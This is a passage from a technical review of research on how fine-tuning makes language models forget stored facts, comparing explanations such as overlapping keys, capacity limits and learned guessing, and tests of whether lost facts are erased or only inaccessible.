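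### Training only part of the network

If learning new facts causes forgetting, preventing the model from learning them should prevent the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in the 1.5-billion-parameter model by freezing some of its weights during training.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out old facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1% | 93% |
| Feed-forward, output matrices only | 9% | 92% |
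| Feed-forward, input matrices only | 24% | 88% |
| Feed-forward, all | 94% | 78% |
| Whole network | 95% | 78% |
| Whole network, no unknown facts in training | – | 96% |

The model with trainable attention still learned the task, answering 95% of the known training questions correctly. But it learned almost none of the new facts, so this is another way to avoid storing them. Training only the feed-forward blocks led to the same learning and forgetting as training the whole model.

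Kaplan and colleagues describe the relation between learning and forgetting as monotonic, meaning that more learning always brings more forgetting. That holds for the large differences in the table but not for small ones. When they trained one type of attention matrix at a time, the model learned about 0.5% of the new facts and recalled between 90% and 93% of the old ones, so it sometimes forgot more than when they trained all the attention weights. They also contradict themselves on the main result, writing in an appendix that training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, while their tables show that it does.

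Attention can store facts, since the attention-only transformer in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* did so when trained from scratch. In the feed-forward blocks, training only the output matrices taught the model just 9% of the new facts, and training the input and output matrices together stored far more than the two stored separately. These results are hard to explain if the output matrix is the memory and the input matrix only computes its keys, because training the output matrices alone should then have been enough.

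### Ordinary instruction data

Developers rarely fine-tune on lists of isolated facts. For a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample responses. They used a larger language model to find examples containing facts and turn those facts into test questions, then kept the questions that the smaller model answered reliably before fine-tuning.

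Accuracy on these questions rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the end of training. That is 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 below the starting point, or 17 and 6 of the test's 229 questions. A loss of 6 questions could easily be chance, and measuring from the highest point of a fluctuating series tends to exaggerate a decline. When only the attention weights were trained, accuracy ended at 86.0%, but the quality of the model's answers fell somewhat. The result is consistent with the controlled experiments, but it does not show that Alpaca's unfamiliar facts caused the decline, because there was no matching run without them.

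### Facts that the model learned by fine-tuning

Some models go through several rounds of fine-tuning and need to retain facts from earlier rounds. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, studied this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until recall was perfect. They then trained them on either other facts or material such as chat, code and mathematics, and tested recall of the first set again.

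| First set of facts | After other facts, average | After LAMA (facts) | After non-fact data, average | After GSM8K (math problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings paired with random strings | 13.5% | 2.1% | 38.9% | 24.4% |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 47.0% | 7.7% | 58.4% | 19.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 39.8% | 4.3% | 57.9% | 9.4% |

These losses are much larger than the losses of knowledge from pretraining. One plausible reason is that pretraining repeats a well-known fact in many wordings, whereas these facts were new to the model and appeared only in one short round of training.

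On average, training on a second set of facts did more damage than training on other data, but results varied widely, and other data could also make a model lose old facts. Recall of the trivia answers fell to 9.4% after training on school-level math problems, but was still 87.6% after training on a harder set of math problems.

Some of the loss after math training may reflect a change in answer format. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected string, and a model trained to write out solutions may no longer reply in that form. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found a similar pattern in broader tests, where fine-tuning lowered performance much more on tasks that required the model to write an answer than on standard benchmarks that did not.

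The wording of a test can matter just as much. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models invented capitals in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". One model could complete that sentence for nearly every country but gave no correct answers when the prompt was a list entry, "Capital of X:". A second model had earlier seen other capitals in five different forms. After the same training on the new capitals, it got 97.7% of the list entries right. Testing with only one wording can therefore give a wrong estimate of how many facts a model has learned or lost. The problem is smaller in Gekhman and Kaplan's experiments, because they used the same question format for fine-tuning and testing.

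### New facts and contradictory facts

A new fact can fill a gap or contradict one the model already stores. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases in three older models, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones about invented people and places. In GPT-2 small, recall of the original 2,000 facts fell only to about 93%.

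They then trained the model on statements that contradicted the 1,000 later facts, such as a different native language for the same person. Recall of the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions, fell below 60%. Recall still fell sharply when they changed only 10 to 100 facts. The two larger models showed the same contrast between training on new facts and training on contradictory ones.

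The example of Milan and Bergadena suggests a partial explanation. The damage there grew with how much the scores had to change to produce the new answer. Contradicting a stored fact requires a large change because the old answer starts with a much higher score than the new one.

It is unclear how much of the damage comes from contradiction itself, because with the whole network trainable, the model needed twice as many epochs to learn contradictory facts as to learn new ones. Clemente and colleagues also ran both cases with LoRA and identical training settings. Contradictory facts again did severe damage, even though the model learned them less well, which suggests that longer training is not the only cause. The result for 10 to 100 facts is less certain because the researchers did not run the same test with equally small sets of non-contradictory facts. Prolonged training on so few examples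 might be harmful whatever they contain.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also wrote contradictory facts into a model, but warns that the results may not carry over to other facts. A related problem it reports is that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. Comparing new and contradictory facts with the size of the weight change held equal would show whether contradiction does any harm beyond requiring larger changes.

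### Larger models

The largest models in these tests of individual facts have 8 billion parameters, not counting PaLM 2-S, whose size Google has not published. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the larger models forgot less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 18 points compared with the control, while the two larger models lost 11 to 12. Their forgetting law also predicts less interference in models with longer internal vectors, all else being equal. But the researchers sorted facts separately for each model, so the models were not tested on quite the same facts, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

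Studies of larger models measure other kinds of forgetting, and they disagree about whether larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measured how well models still predicted their pretraining text. Small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more of it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models lost more domain knowledge and reasoning ability. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities.

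Differences in training settings could explain some of this disagreement. When *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* repeated its experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, fine-tuning still caused catastrophic forgetting under some settings, but under others the model learned the new task about equally well and forgot little or nothing. These experiments trained the model on tasks, which a model can often learn without storing many new facts, so they do not show whether carefully chosen settings would protect old facts in a model that has to memorize thousands of new ones.

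## Is the cause overlapping keys, lack of capacity or learned guessing?

Language models lose old facts as they learn new ones. According to the forgetting law, this happens because new keys overlap with old ones. But a model would also lose old facts if it had run out of capacity or learned to guess. Kaplan and colleagues compare what each explanation predicts.

If overlapping keys are the cause, the damage should be selective. New facts about invented towns should damage facts about real towns, and the damage should decrease as the invented names become less like real ones.

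If lack of capacity is the cause, forgetting should depend on how many new facts the model learns, not on which names they contain. A million new facts should displace more old ones than a thousand would, and the losses should spread across everything the model has stored.

The learned guessing explanation concerns the model's behavior rather than its storage. Fine-tuning trains a model to give the expected answer to every training question, even when the model has no information about the subject. The model may learn to produce something plausible rather than retrieve a fact. Schulman (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that training on sample answers is not enough to prevent hallucination. According to Kaplan and colleagues, if learned guessing is the cause, any set of unknown facts should do similar damage, whatever the names look like.

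### What models learn from questions they cannot answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a precise version of learned guessing. Suppose a model has no useful information about some of its training questions. It can still reduce its error on them by giving the same probabilities in reply to all of them, chosen to fit their answers $a_i$ as well as possible:

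$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(a_i).$$

The best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar questions. If 30% of them have the answer Greece, the guess gives Greece a probability of 0.3. Kang and colleagues propose that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and uses it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

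They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, A to D. They trained one model on each of two training sets, which differed only in their unfamiliar questions. The correct answers to these questions were spread evenly over the four letters in the first set, and split equally between B and C in the second. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

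In a similar test with trivia questions, researchers changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know". The trained model declined to answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned regardless of whether the question was familiar. How often that model declined did not depend on familiarity.

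Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward for each answer. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when declining to answer also lost 3 points, and increasingly declined when declining scored 0.

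The biography experiment of Becker and colleagues supports the same idea with ordinary instruction data. Each of their training sets contained 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, so the number of refusals cannot explain why the model refused far more often after training on claims it could recall. The answers did differ in length, averaging 16.5 claims when the model could recall them and 12.6 when it could not.

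These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond when it lacks an answer. They provide much less evidence about facts the model does know. Kang and colleagues' models still answered most familiar questions correctly. The model that Becker and colleagues trained on unknown claims declined so rarely that it wrote more supported claims in total than the one trained on known claims (3,680 against 2,679). The "I don't know" experiment of Gekhman and colleagues doesn't resolve the question either, because replacing the unknown answers removed both the encouragement to guess and the new facts.

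### How guessing could damage known facts

Learned guessing can explain forgetting only if it spreads to questions the model could already answer. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) describes one way this could happen, using a simplified transformer that divides its attention between the subject of a question and the words for the relation, such as "the capital of". The transformer needs the subject to retrieve the stored fact. Training on poorly stored facts can shift attention from the subject to the relation. Because the same relation words appear in every question of that kind, the shift also affects questions about well-known subjects. The model still answers with a capital, but the country in the question has less influence on which one.

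*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a change of this kind in trained language models. After learning new facts, the models attended less to the key names in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored attention to the names and reduced the errors. The errors depended less on the overall share of new facts than on whether all the facts of one kind were new. Learned guessing would explain this, since a model loses little accuracy by ignoring the name if it has stored none of the answers. Overlapping keys would also explain it, because questions of the same kind have similar keys.

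However, forgetting does not require the attention weights to change. Kaplan and colleagues saw just as much forgetting when they trained only the feed-forward blocks. Attention patterns could still have changed, because the feed-forward blocks alter the input to later attention blocks, but in Zucchet and colleagues' model these patterns stayed almost the same.

The common shift in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggests another possibility, that guessing and overlap may be two parts of one process. The paper does not describe the shift as guessing, but the shift resembles the blind guess of Kang and colleagues. On this reading, the model first learns which answers are common among the new facts, and the part that all keys share carries this preference over to the old questions. When recall in the minimal memory was lowest, 82% of the answers to group A's questions came from the half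 of the vocabulary that contained the new answers, and the memory favored the most frequent of them.

### Invented towns and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues tested the predictions by teaching Qwen 2.5 1.5B new answers to a single question, which asks what country a place is in. They made names like Bergadena by recombining the first, middle and last tokens of real place names, and discarded any that were real places. For comparison, they used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned real countries to both kinds of place at random, in roughly equal numbers.

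The model learned all the new facts in every run, from 1,000 facts to 1,000,000, and kept answering at least 90% of the known training questions. Differences in forgetting are therefore not due to how well it learned the new facts. With a million name-like places, recall of the held-out old facts fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With identifiers, the drop stayed between 0 and 4 points at every scale.

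A shortage of capacity doesn't easily explain this result, because a million identifiers with their countries contain at least as much information as a million invented towns with theirs. The result also contradicts the idea that training on any unknown fact leads to the same harmful guessing, since both kinds of place were new to the model.

Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of key by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens from the identifiers. They compared all four kinds at 10,000 facts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for the new places were to those for real cities. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize real cities from their vectors and applied it to the new places.

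| New keys | Average cosine with real cities, last layer | Classifier's probability of "city" | Recall of old facts lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Names with two replaced tokens | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Names with one replaced token | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rises with similarity at every step, so it does not begin only when a key looks like a name. The cosines had the same order in every layer after the earliest ones. The classifier was less dependable, because it gave a clear order only in the last few layers and did not separate the four kinds in one of two smaller repetitions.

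The experiment changes more than the overlap, though. The name-like keys share tokens with real place names, and replacing those tokens makes a key both less similar to real cities and less likely to contain part of a real name. The damage could depend on the shared tokens, on a general resemblance to cities, or on both. Testing invented names that resemble cities but share no tokens with the old facts would help separate these possibilities.

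The results also don't rule out the kind of guessing that Kang and colleagues propose, in which the model guesses only when a question seems unfamiliar. A model can easily tell Loc_fcfb46ee from Milan, so it could learn to guess only about identifiers. Bergadena looks like a real but obscure town, so a habit of guessing about such names might spread to real ones. This would also produce the order in the table.

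One reason to doubt that the model has learned to guess is that the held-out facts were highly known, and Kang and colleagues' models continued to answer familiar questions well. The wrong answers would provide a better test. If the model is guessing, its mistakes should follow the overall frequencies of the new answers. If overlapping keys are the cause, a mistake about Milan should more often name the country of the invented towns whose keys are closest to Milan's.

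### Changing the answers and tracking the drift

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the answers mattered as well as the names. They paired both kinds of place with three kinds of answer and trained on a million facts in each case.

| New keys | Real countries | Invented country names | Identifier-style labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Random identifiers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

*Recall of old facts lost, in percentage points.*

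In these data, the choice of key changed the loss by at least 34 points, while the kind of answer changed it by at most 3.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared how far the internal vectors of old entities drifted while the model learned 10,000 new facts with each kind of key. In the first epoch, drift rose to about 5% for both kinds as the model learned the question format. It then stayed near 5% for identifiers but rose to about 11% for name-like places. With self-distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities, drift stayed near 5% for name-like places, and the model forgot much less.

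Drift and forgetting thus rise together, as expected if overlapping facts interfere. But the measurement does not show that the drift causes the forgetting, and the first 5% seems to do little harm. The old entities' vectors also moved away from those of the new places, and the average cosine between them fell by about 0.09. According to the forgetting law, this should reduce later interference.

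### When a model has no room left

The evidence for lack of capacity comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish text, about 17,000 tokens per parameter. They cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, this model could store 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

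They first varied the proportion of Spanish in the original training data. No mixture gave the small model low error on both languages. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, because the model saw both languages throughout training.

They then fine-tuned two versions of the model on Spanish. One had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and the other on only 20, which is close to the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. To protect the model's English, they penalized changes in its predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. The lightly trained version improved in Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve only by losing some English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much.

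In further experiments, Marek and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining length and model size. They fine-tuned each model until it reached a fixed error on Spanish, stopping after 100 epochs if it had not. Models pretrained for longer forgot more than others of the same size, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining error. Every model reached the Spanish target with a weak penalty but forgot a great deal. The small or heavily pretrained models never reached it when the penalty was strong.

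Size had a similar effect when they trained models on general web text and then on mathematics. Among models with the same pretraining error, larger ones forgot less, with or without a penalty that protected the old predictions. The penalty made a much bigger difference than size.

Besides filling a model up, longer training may change how its weights respond to further training, which could have the same effect as a lack of space. Marek and colleagues mention earlier work in which longer pretraining made models harder to fine-tune. The models' failure to learn both languages from scratch makes a real capacity limit more plausible. Still, Marek and colleagues infer capacity from model size and pretraining error rather than measuring how much information a model holds. Nearly all their models have 46 million parameters or fewer, and the capacity experiments measure how well models predict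 text, not whether they recall individual facts.

### Why overlap and capacity can both matter

Suppose a model can hold C bits, its old knowledge takes up O bits, and the new material needs another N. If old and new have nothing in common, the model must lose at least

$$\max(0,\; O + N - C)$$

bits, however it is trained. This is a minimum, and gradient descent can lose far more. In the two-dimensional example, training on Bergadena alone destroyed the answer for Milan even though another matrix could have held both. Capacity determines whether suitable weights exist, while overlap affects whether training on the new facts alone will find them.

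Marek and colleagues observed both kinds of loss. With a strong enough penalty, their lightly trained model could learn more Spanish without losing English, so it had spare capacity. With a weak penalty, even models with spare capacity forgot severely. For the heavily trained model, no penalty could prevent a tradeoff between learning Spanish and keeping English.

Capacity is unlikely to explain the losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so a million new facts require about 7.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 3 billion bits, about 400 times as much. Pretraining may already have used most of that space, since Marek and colleagues note that developers train some models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But the facts about identifiers required the same space for their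 answers and did little damage. Self-distillation also let the model learn 10,000 name-like facts at the usual pace while losing only about 3 points on old ones, so some setting of the weights can store nearly all of both.

Kaplan and colleagues did not run that second check with a million facts, where the loss was largest. Local capacity might still matter there. Storing different answers under similar keys takes larger weights, as in the matrix for Milan and Bergadena, and leaves less room for error. A million name-like places could therefore crowd the part of the memory that holds real cities, even if the model as a whole has plenty of space. This is a conjecture, but as long as it remains possible, a test based on the total number of bits cannot fully separate capacity from overlap.

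### Do the new answers matter, and do old facts move together?

Kaplan et al. find that the kind of new answer hardly matters, but Palit et al. find that recall collapses when the new answers come from a different part of the vocabulary than the old ones. They also disagree about how the internal vectors of old facts move: Kaplan et al. find that the vectors rearrange relative to one another, while Palit et al. find that they first move together.

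Timing accounts for some of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues compared the kinds of answer after the model had learned every new fact. By then, a common shift could have appeared and faded, leaving the slower fact-specific drift. In the transformer with feed-forward blocks that Palit and colleagues trained, this drift became larger than the common shift after about 90 steps, so a measurement late in training would mostly detect rearrangement.

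But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the source of the new answers still made a difference late in Palit and colleagues' experiments. In the same transformer, recall of old facts was 94% after 1,000 steps when the new answers came from both halves of the vocabulary, but recall of group A ended at 75% when the new answers came only from the other half. Kaplan and colleagues also saw no early collapse in their main experiment, where recall of the held-out facts rose at first.

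The known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' training data may have prevented a collapse by acting as replay. This fits a test on the minimal memory, in which Palit and colleagues added 16 of the 128 old facts to the training data. Recall of the other old facts rose from 17% to 50% at the lowest point of the collapse, but only from 54% to 62% at the end of training. Known facts in the training data could thus suppress the common shift while doing little about the drift. Applying this to Kaplan and colleagues' results is a conjecture, and it is least certain for the runs with a million new facts, where known facts may have made up only a small share of the data.

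The two papers also vary the answers differently. Palit and colleagues change whether the new answers come from the same list as the old ones, while Kaplan and colleagues change what the answers look like, which partly changes where they lie. Real countries are also the answers to the old questions, so using them as new answers resembles the case in which Palit and colleagues found no collapse. Invented country names contain pieces of real ones and may not lie far from them. The identifier-style labels come closest to a separate set of answers. With name-like keys, they caused the largest loss, but by a margin of only 3 points.

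The evidence that old facts rearrange is weaker than it first appears. Kaplan and colleagues measured the average change in the cosine between pairs of old entities, which was about 0.07 in ordinary fine-tuning and 0.02 with self-distillation. They interpret a large change as a sign that the vectors did not simply move together. But moving two vectors together can also change their cosine, because it depends on where they start as well as on the difference between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8. In the minimal memory of Palit and colleagues, the average cosine between old facts likewise rose from 0.06 to 0.54 during the collapse, mostly because of the common shift.

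The papers also look at different vectors. Kaplan and colleagues take theirs from the middle of the network, at the end of the place name, where the vectors are closer to keys. Palit and colleagues use vectors from just before the output, at the position where the model is about to answer. Both descriptions could be correct, because the keys could rearrange while the retrieved answers move together.

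### An experiment that could decide

Palit and colleagues tested whether it matters where the new answers lie, but only in their minimal memory and small transformers. In OLMo 2 1B, they always chose new answers that differed from the old ones. A direct test would be to fine-tune one pretrained model on new places and their countries while tracking old facts whose answers come from one half of a list of real countries. The new answers would come either from both halves or only from the other half. Both conditions would use the same number of countries, to keep repetition equal, and only real countries, so that the answers differ in where they lie but not in what they look like.

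Researchers could repeat both versions with name-like places and with identifiers, each with and without known facts in the training data. They would need to test the old facts every few steps and again once the model had learned all the new ones. At each test, they could read the internal vectors at both locations and split their movement into the average across facts and the part specific to each fact. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores would show how much of the forgetting comes from the common shift.

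If the papers describe different stages of the same process, new answers from the other half should make recall collapse early with both kinds of key, at least when the training data contains no known facts. Recall should then largely recover, and the remaining loss should depend mainly on the names. If answers from the other half caused a larger lasting loss with the names held fixed, that would mean Kaplan and colleagues' finding about answers does not extend beyond their own data. If recall never collapsed, even without known facts in training, the common shift would be a poor explanation for this kind of forgetting in pretrained models.

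## Is a forgotten fact erased or only out of reach?

A language model that answers a question wrongly after fine-tuning may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but fail to retrieve it. Psychologists make the same distinction for human memory, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites 1966 work on it by Tulving and Pearlstone. The distinction matters because a better prompt or a little training can bring back a fact that is only out of reach, whereas developers have to teach an erased fact again.

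The simple memories with 1,000 dimensions show both kinds of loss. The additive rule never removes an old fact's outer product, so a wrong answer means only that cross-talk has raised another answer's score above the right one's. Under the error-correcting rule, about 0.00005 of the old value remains after 10,000 writes, while the best wrong answer scores 0.12. No realistic test could detect so small a remainder, so the fact is effectively erased.

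Researchers look for surviving facts by retraining the model, changing the prompt, checking what probability the model gives the fact, reading its internal states, or undoing part of the weight change. If one of these tests recovers the right answer, the fact has survived, unless the test itself supplied the answer. A failed test is weaker evidence that the fact was erased, because another test might have found it.

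### Retraining the model

If a model relearns a forgotten fact faster than it learns a comparable new one, some of the old fact has probably survived. Ebbinghaus measured this effect, called savings, in human memory in 1885. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, looked for it in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. They trained the network on sums involving 1 and then on sums involving 2, after which it got only 12.5% of the sums involving 1 right. Then they trained it on the sums involving 1 again, mixed with sums involving 3, which it had never seen. After three epochs, it got 86.3% of the sums involving 1 right.

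That quick rise alone is not evidence of savings, because the network did about as well on the threes over the first five epochs. But it made significantly fewer errors on the ones over the first 25 epochs. An untrained network learned both sets equally fast, so the threes were not simply harder.

A lack of savings would not have proved erasure. In the Milan and Bergadena example, two steps of training on Bergadena left Milan with a margin of −0.11. One step of retraining on Milan would raise that to about 0.95, while a new city whose key overlapped with neither city's key would go from 0 to 1.00 in one step. The outer product that first stored Milan is still part of the matrix, but Milan shows no savings because retraining has to overcome the competing answer first.

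*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that fine-tuning taught a model facts much more readily if the model already had latent knowledge of them. But latent knowledge did not protect correct answers from later loss, so a model that relearns a fact quickly may still forget it again.

Relearning also shows the model the answer it is supposed to have kept. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by retraining on other facts. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on questions about the same people, until it answered nearly all the questions correctly. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10% within 150 steps.

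The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps still got nearly 100% right, and a copy from the end of training got 96%. One person's birth date gives no clue to another's, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. The remaining 4% may be facts the model really lost.

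Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of *task alignment*, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular kind of question. They saw a similar effect with refusals. Training on ten examples made Llama 2 7B Chat stop refusing harmful requests, and training on ten refusals brought its safety score back from 0% to about 99%. The common shift in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* could be one concrete form of this loss.

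The lowest layers seem to matter most. When the researchers froze the input embeddings and the bottom seven layers and stopped training early, the model kept 44% of its old answers instead of 11% and still learned the new ones. Replaying a fifth of the old data kept 77% of the old answers, so freezing prevented only part of the loss.

### Changing the question

Changing the prompt can recover abilities that seemed lost, without any training. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that fine-tuning biases how a model infers which task a prompt calls for, so that it treats other prompts as if they were fine-tuning tasks. Abilities that seemed lost came back when the researchers made the prompts less like the fine-tuning data. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2025)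 reports that adding part of a worked solution to the prompt restored performance. The partial solution could give away some of the answer, but adding a meaningless suffix, which could not, also restored performance.

A model tested with many prompts will get some answers right by luck. If it picks a country at random from 200, it has about a 5% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten attempts. Researchers therefore need to compare the recovered answers with the model's answers to questions about facts it never learned.

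Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, varied the wording of prompts to test 13 models, which they had not fine-tuned themselves, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having *encoded* a fact if it could usually supply the missing name or date when given the passage that led up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. To count as *knowing* the fact, it had to answer four questions, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object.

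By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. When the models could reason before answering, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning let models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. We would expect a smaller difference if reasoning only produced better guesses, although related knowledge could also help a model work out an answer.

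The gap between encoding and knowing comes partly from how the study defines them. A fact is encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the definitions create a smaller gap than this. The study does not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so it provides no direct evidence about forgetting. But it does show that models often fail to retrieve stored facts even without new training, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence of erasure.

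### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tracked the probability a model assigned to facts as it forgot them. They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by training a LoRA adapter for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting on the next. Most of the facts conflicted with general knowledge, such as the claim that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

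In one version of the experiment, each write repeated a single statement in two fixed formats. In the other, each write used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact in a given situation. The test questions were new, and some required the model to apply the fact, for example by explaining how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

After the twentieth write, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts when each write had repeated one statement, and 46% when each write had used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the results were 3% and 37%. The researchers also trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had the fact in its prompt. Even with varied prompts, the model trained this way answered only 13% to 31% of the questions about earlier facts correctly.

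To test whether varied examples made a fact more durable or made later writes less harmful, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact and then ten others, choosing the method separately for each stage. They repeated this with 24 different first facts.

| How they wrote the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
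| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

*Correct answers about the first fact after the ten later writes.*

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average. Using them for the first fact lowered it by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Varied examples therefore protect facts already in the model rather than the fact they teach. Some of the benefit may come from the smaller weight changes they produce, which the researchers did not control for.

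They also tried to reduce interference by penalizing overlap between the input directions that successive LoRA additions respond to. The penalty cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. It did not clearly improve accuracy on questions that required using or combining facts, which was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

This is weak evidence against key overlap as a cause of forgetting. Two random sets of 16 directions in Qwen3 4B's 2,560-dimensional internal space would overlap by about 0.006, so the penalty had little excess overlap to remove. The penalty also compares the updates with one another, but the damage to an old fact depends on how strongly a new update responds to that fact's key.

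The evidence that forgotten facts survive comes from facts the model seemed to have lost completely. In the runs with repeated statements, the model got every question about an earlier fact wrong in 54 cases, counting the same fact separately in each of three runs. Writing these facts had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating them, and a median of 69% of that gain remained at the end. Some of the remaining gain could be unrelated to the specific facts, since later writes may make similar sentences more likely whatever they state. A comparison with similar sentences about facts that were never written would show how much of the gain is specific to the written facts.

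The wrong answers also suggest competition between facts. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact written later. The error-correcting memory fails in the same way when its keys share a part.

Part of the decline may come from a loss of general ability rather than of memory. After twenty writes with varied examples, the model's score on a general test of 100 items fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when the researchers put the written facts back into the prompt, the model correctly answered 77.4% of the questions about using and combining them, compared with about 46% for the earlier facts without the facts in the prompt. The general decline therefore cannot account for most of the forgetting in those runs. The researchers report no such check for the repeated statements, where forgetting was nearly total.

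### Reading and changing the model's insides

Researchers can also look for an answer in the model's internal states, usually by training a small classifier to read it from them. The classifier has to work on facts outside its training set, since otherwise it might have memorized the answers. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) recovered supposedly deleted facts from internal states and by rephrasing questions. A successful classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it to answer.

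Changing a model's internal state tests directly whether a fact is still stored but out of reach. Jang and colleagues used their model that could give its invented capitals in full sentences but not in list entries. When they replaced the state just before the answer in the list entry with the corresponding state from the full sentence, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Adding a single direction derived from questions about birth years also raised accuracy, to 91.0%. That direction cannot contain the names of capitals, so copying in the answer could explain the first gain but not this one. These facts were newly learned rather than forgotten, but the experiment shows how completely a state just before the answer can block access to a stored fact.

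Undoing a weight change raises the same concern about where the answer comes from. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights would bring back every fact, but only because the copy contains them, so it wouldn't show whether the changed weights still held them. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided this problem for ROME and MEMIT, two methods that edit facts by changing feed-forward weights directly. Using 3,000 edits, they trained a mask that sets selected entries of an edited matrix to zero, then applied the same mask to edits not used in training.

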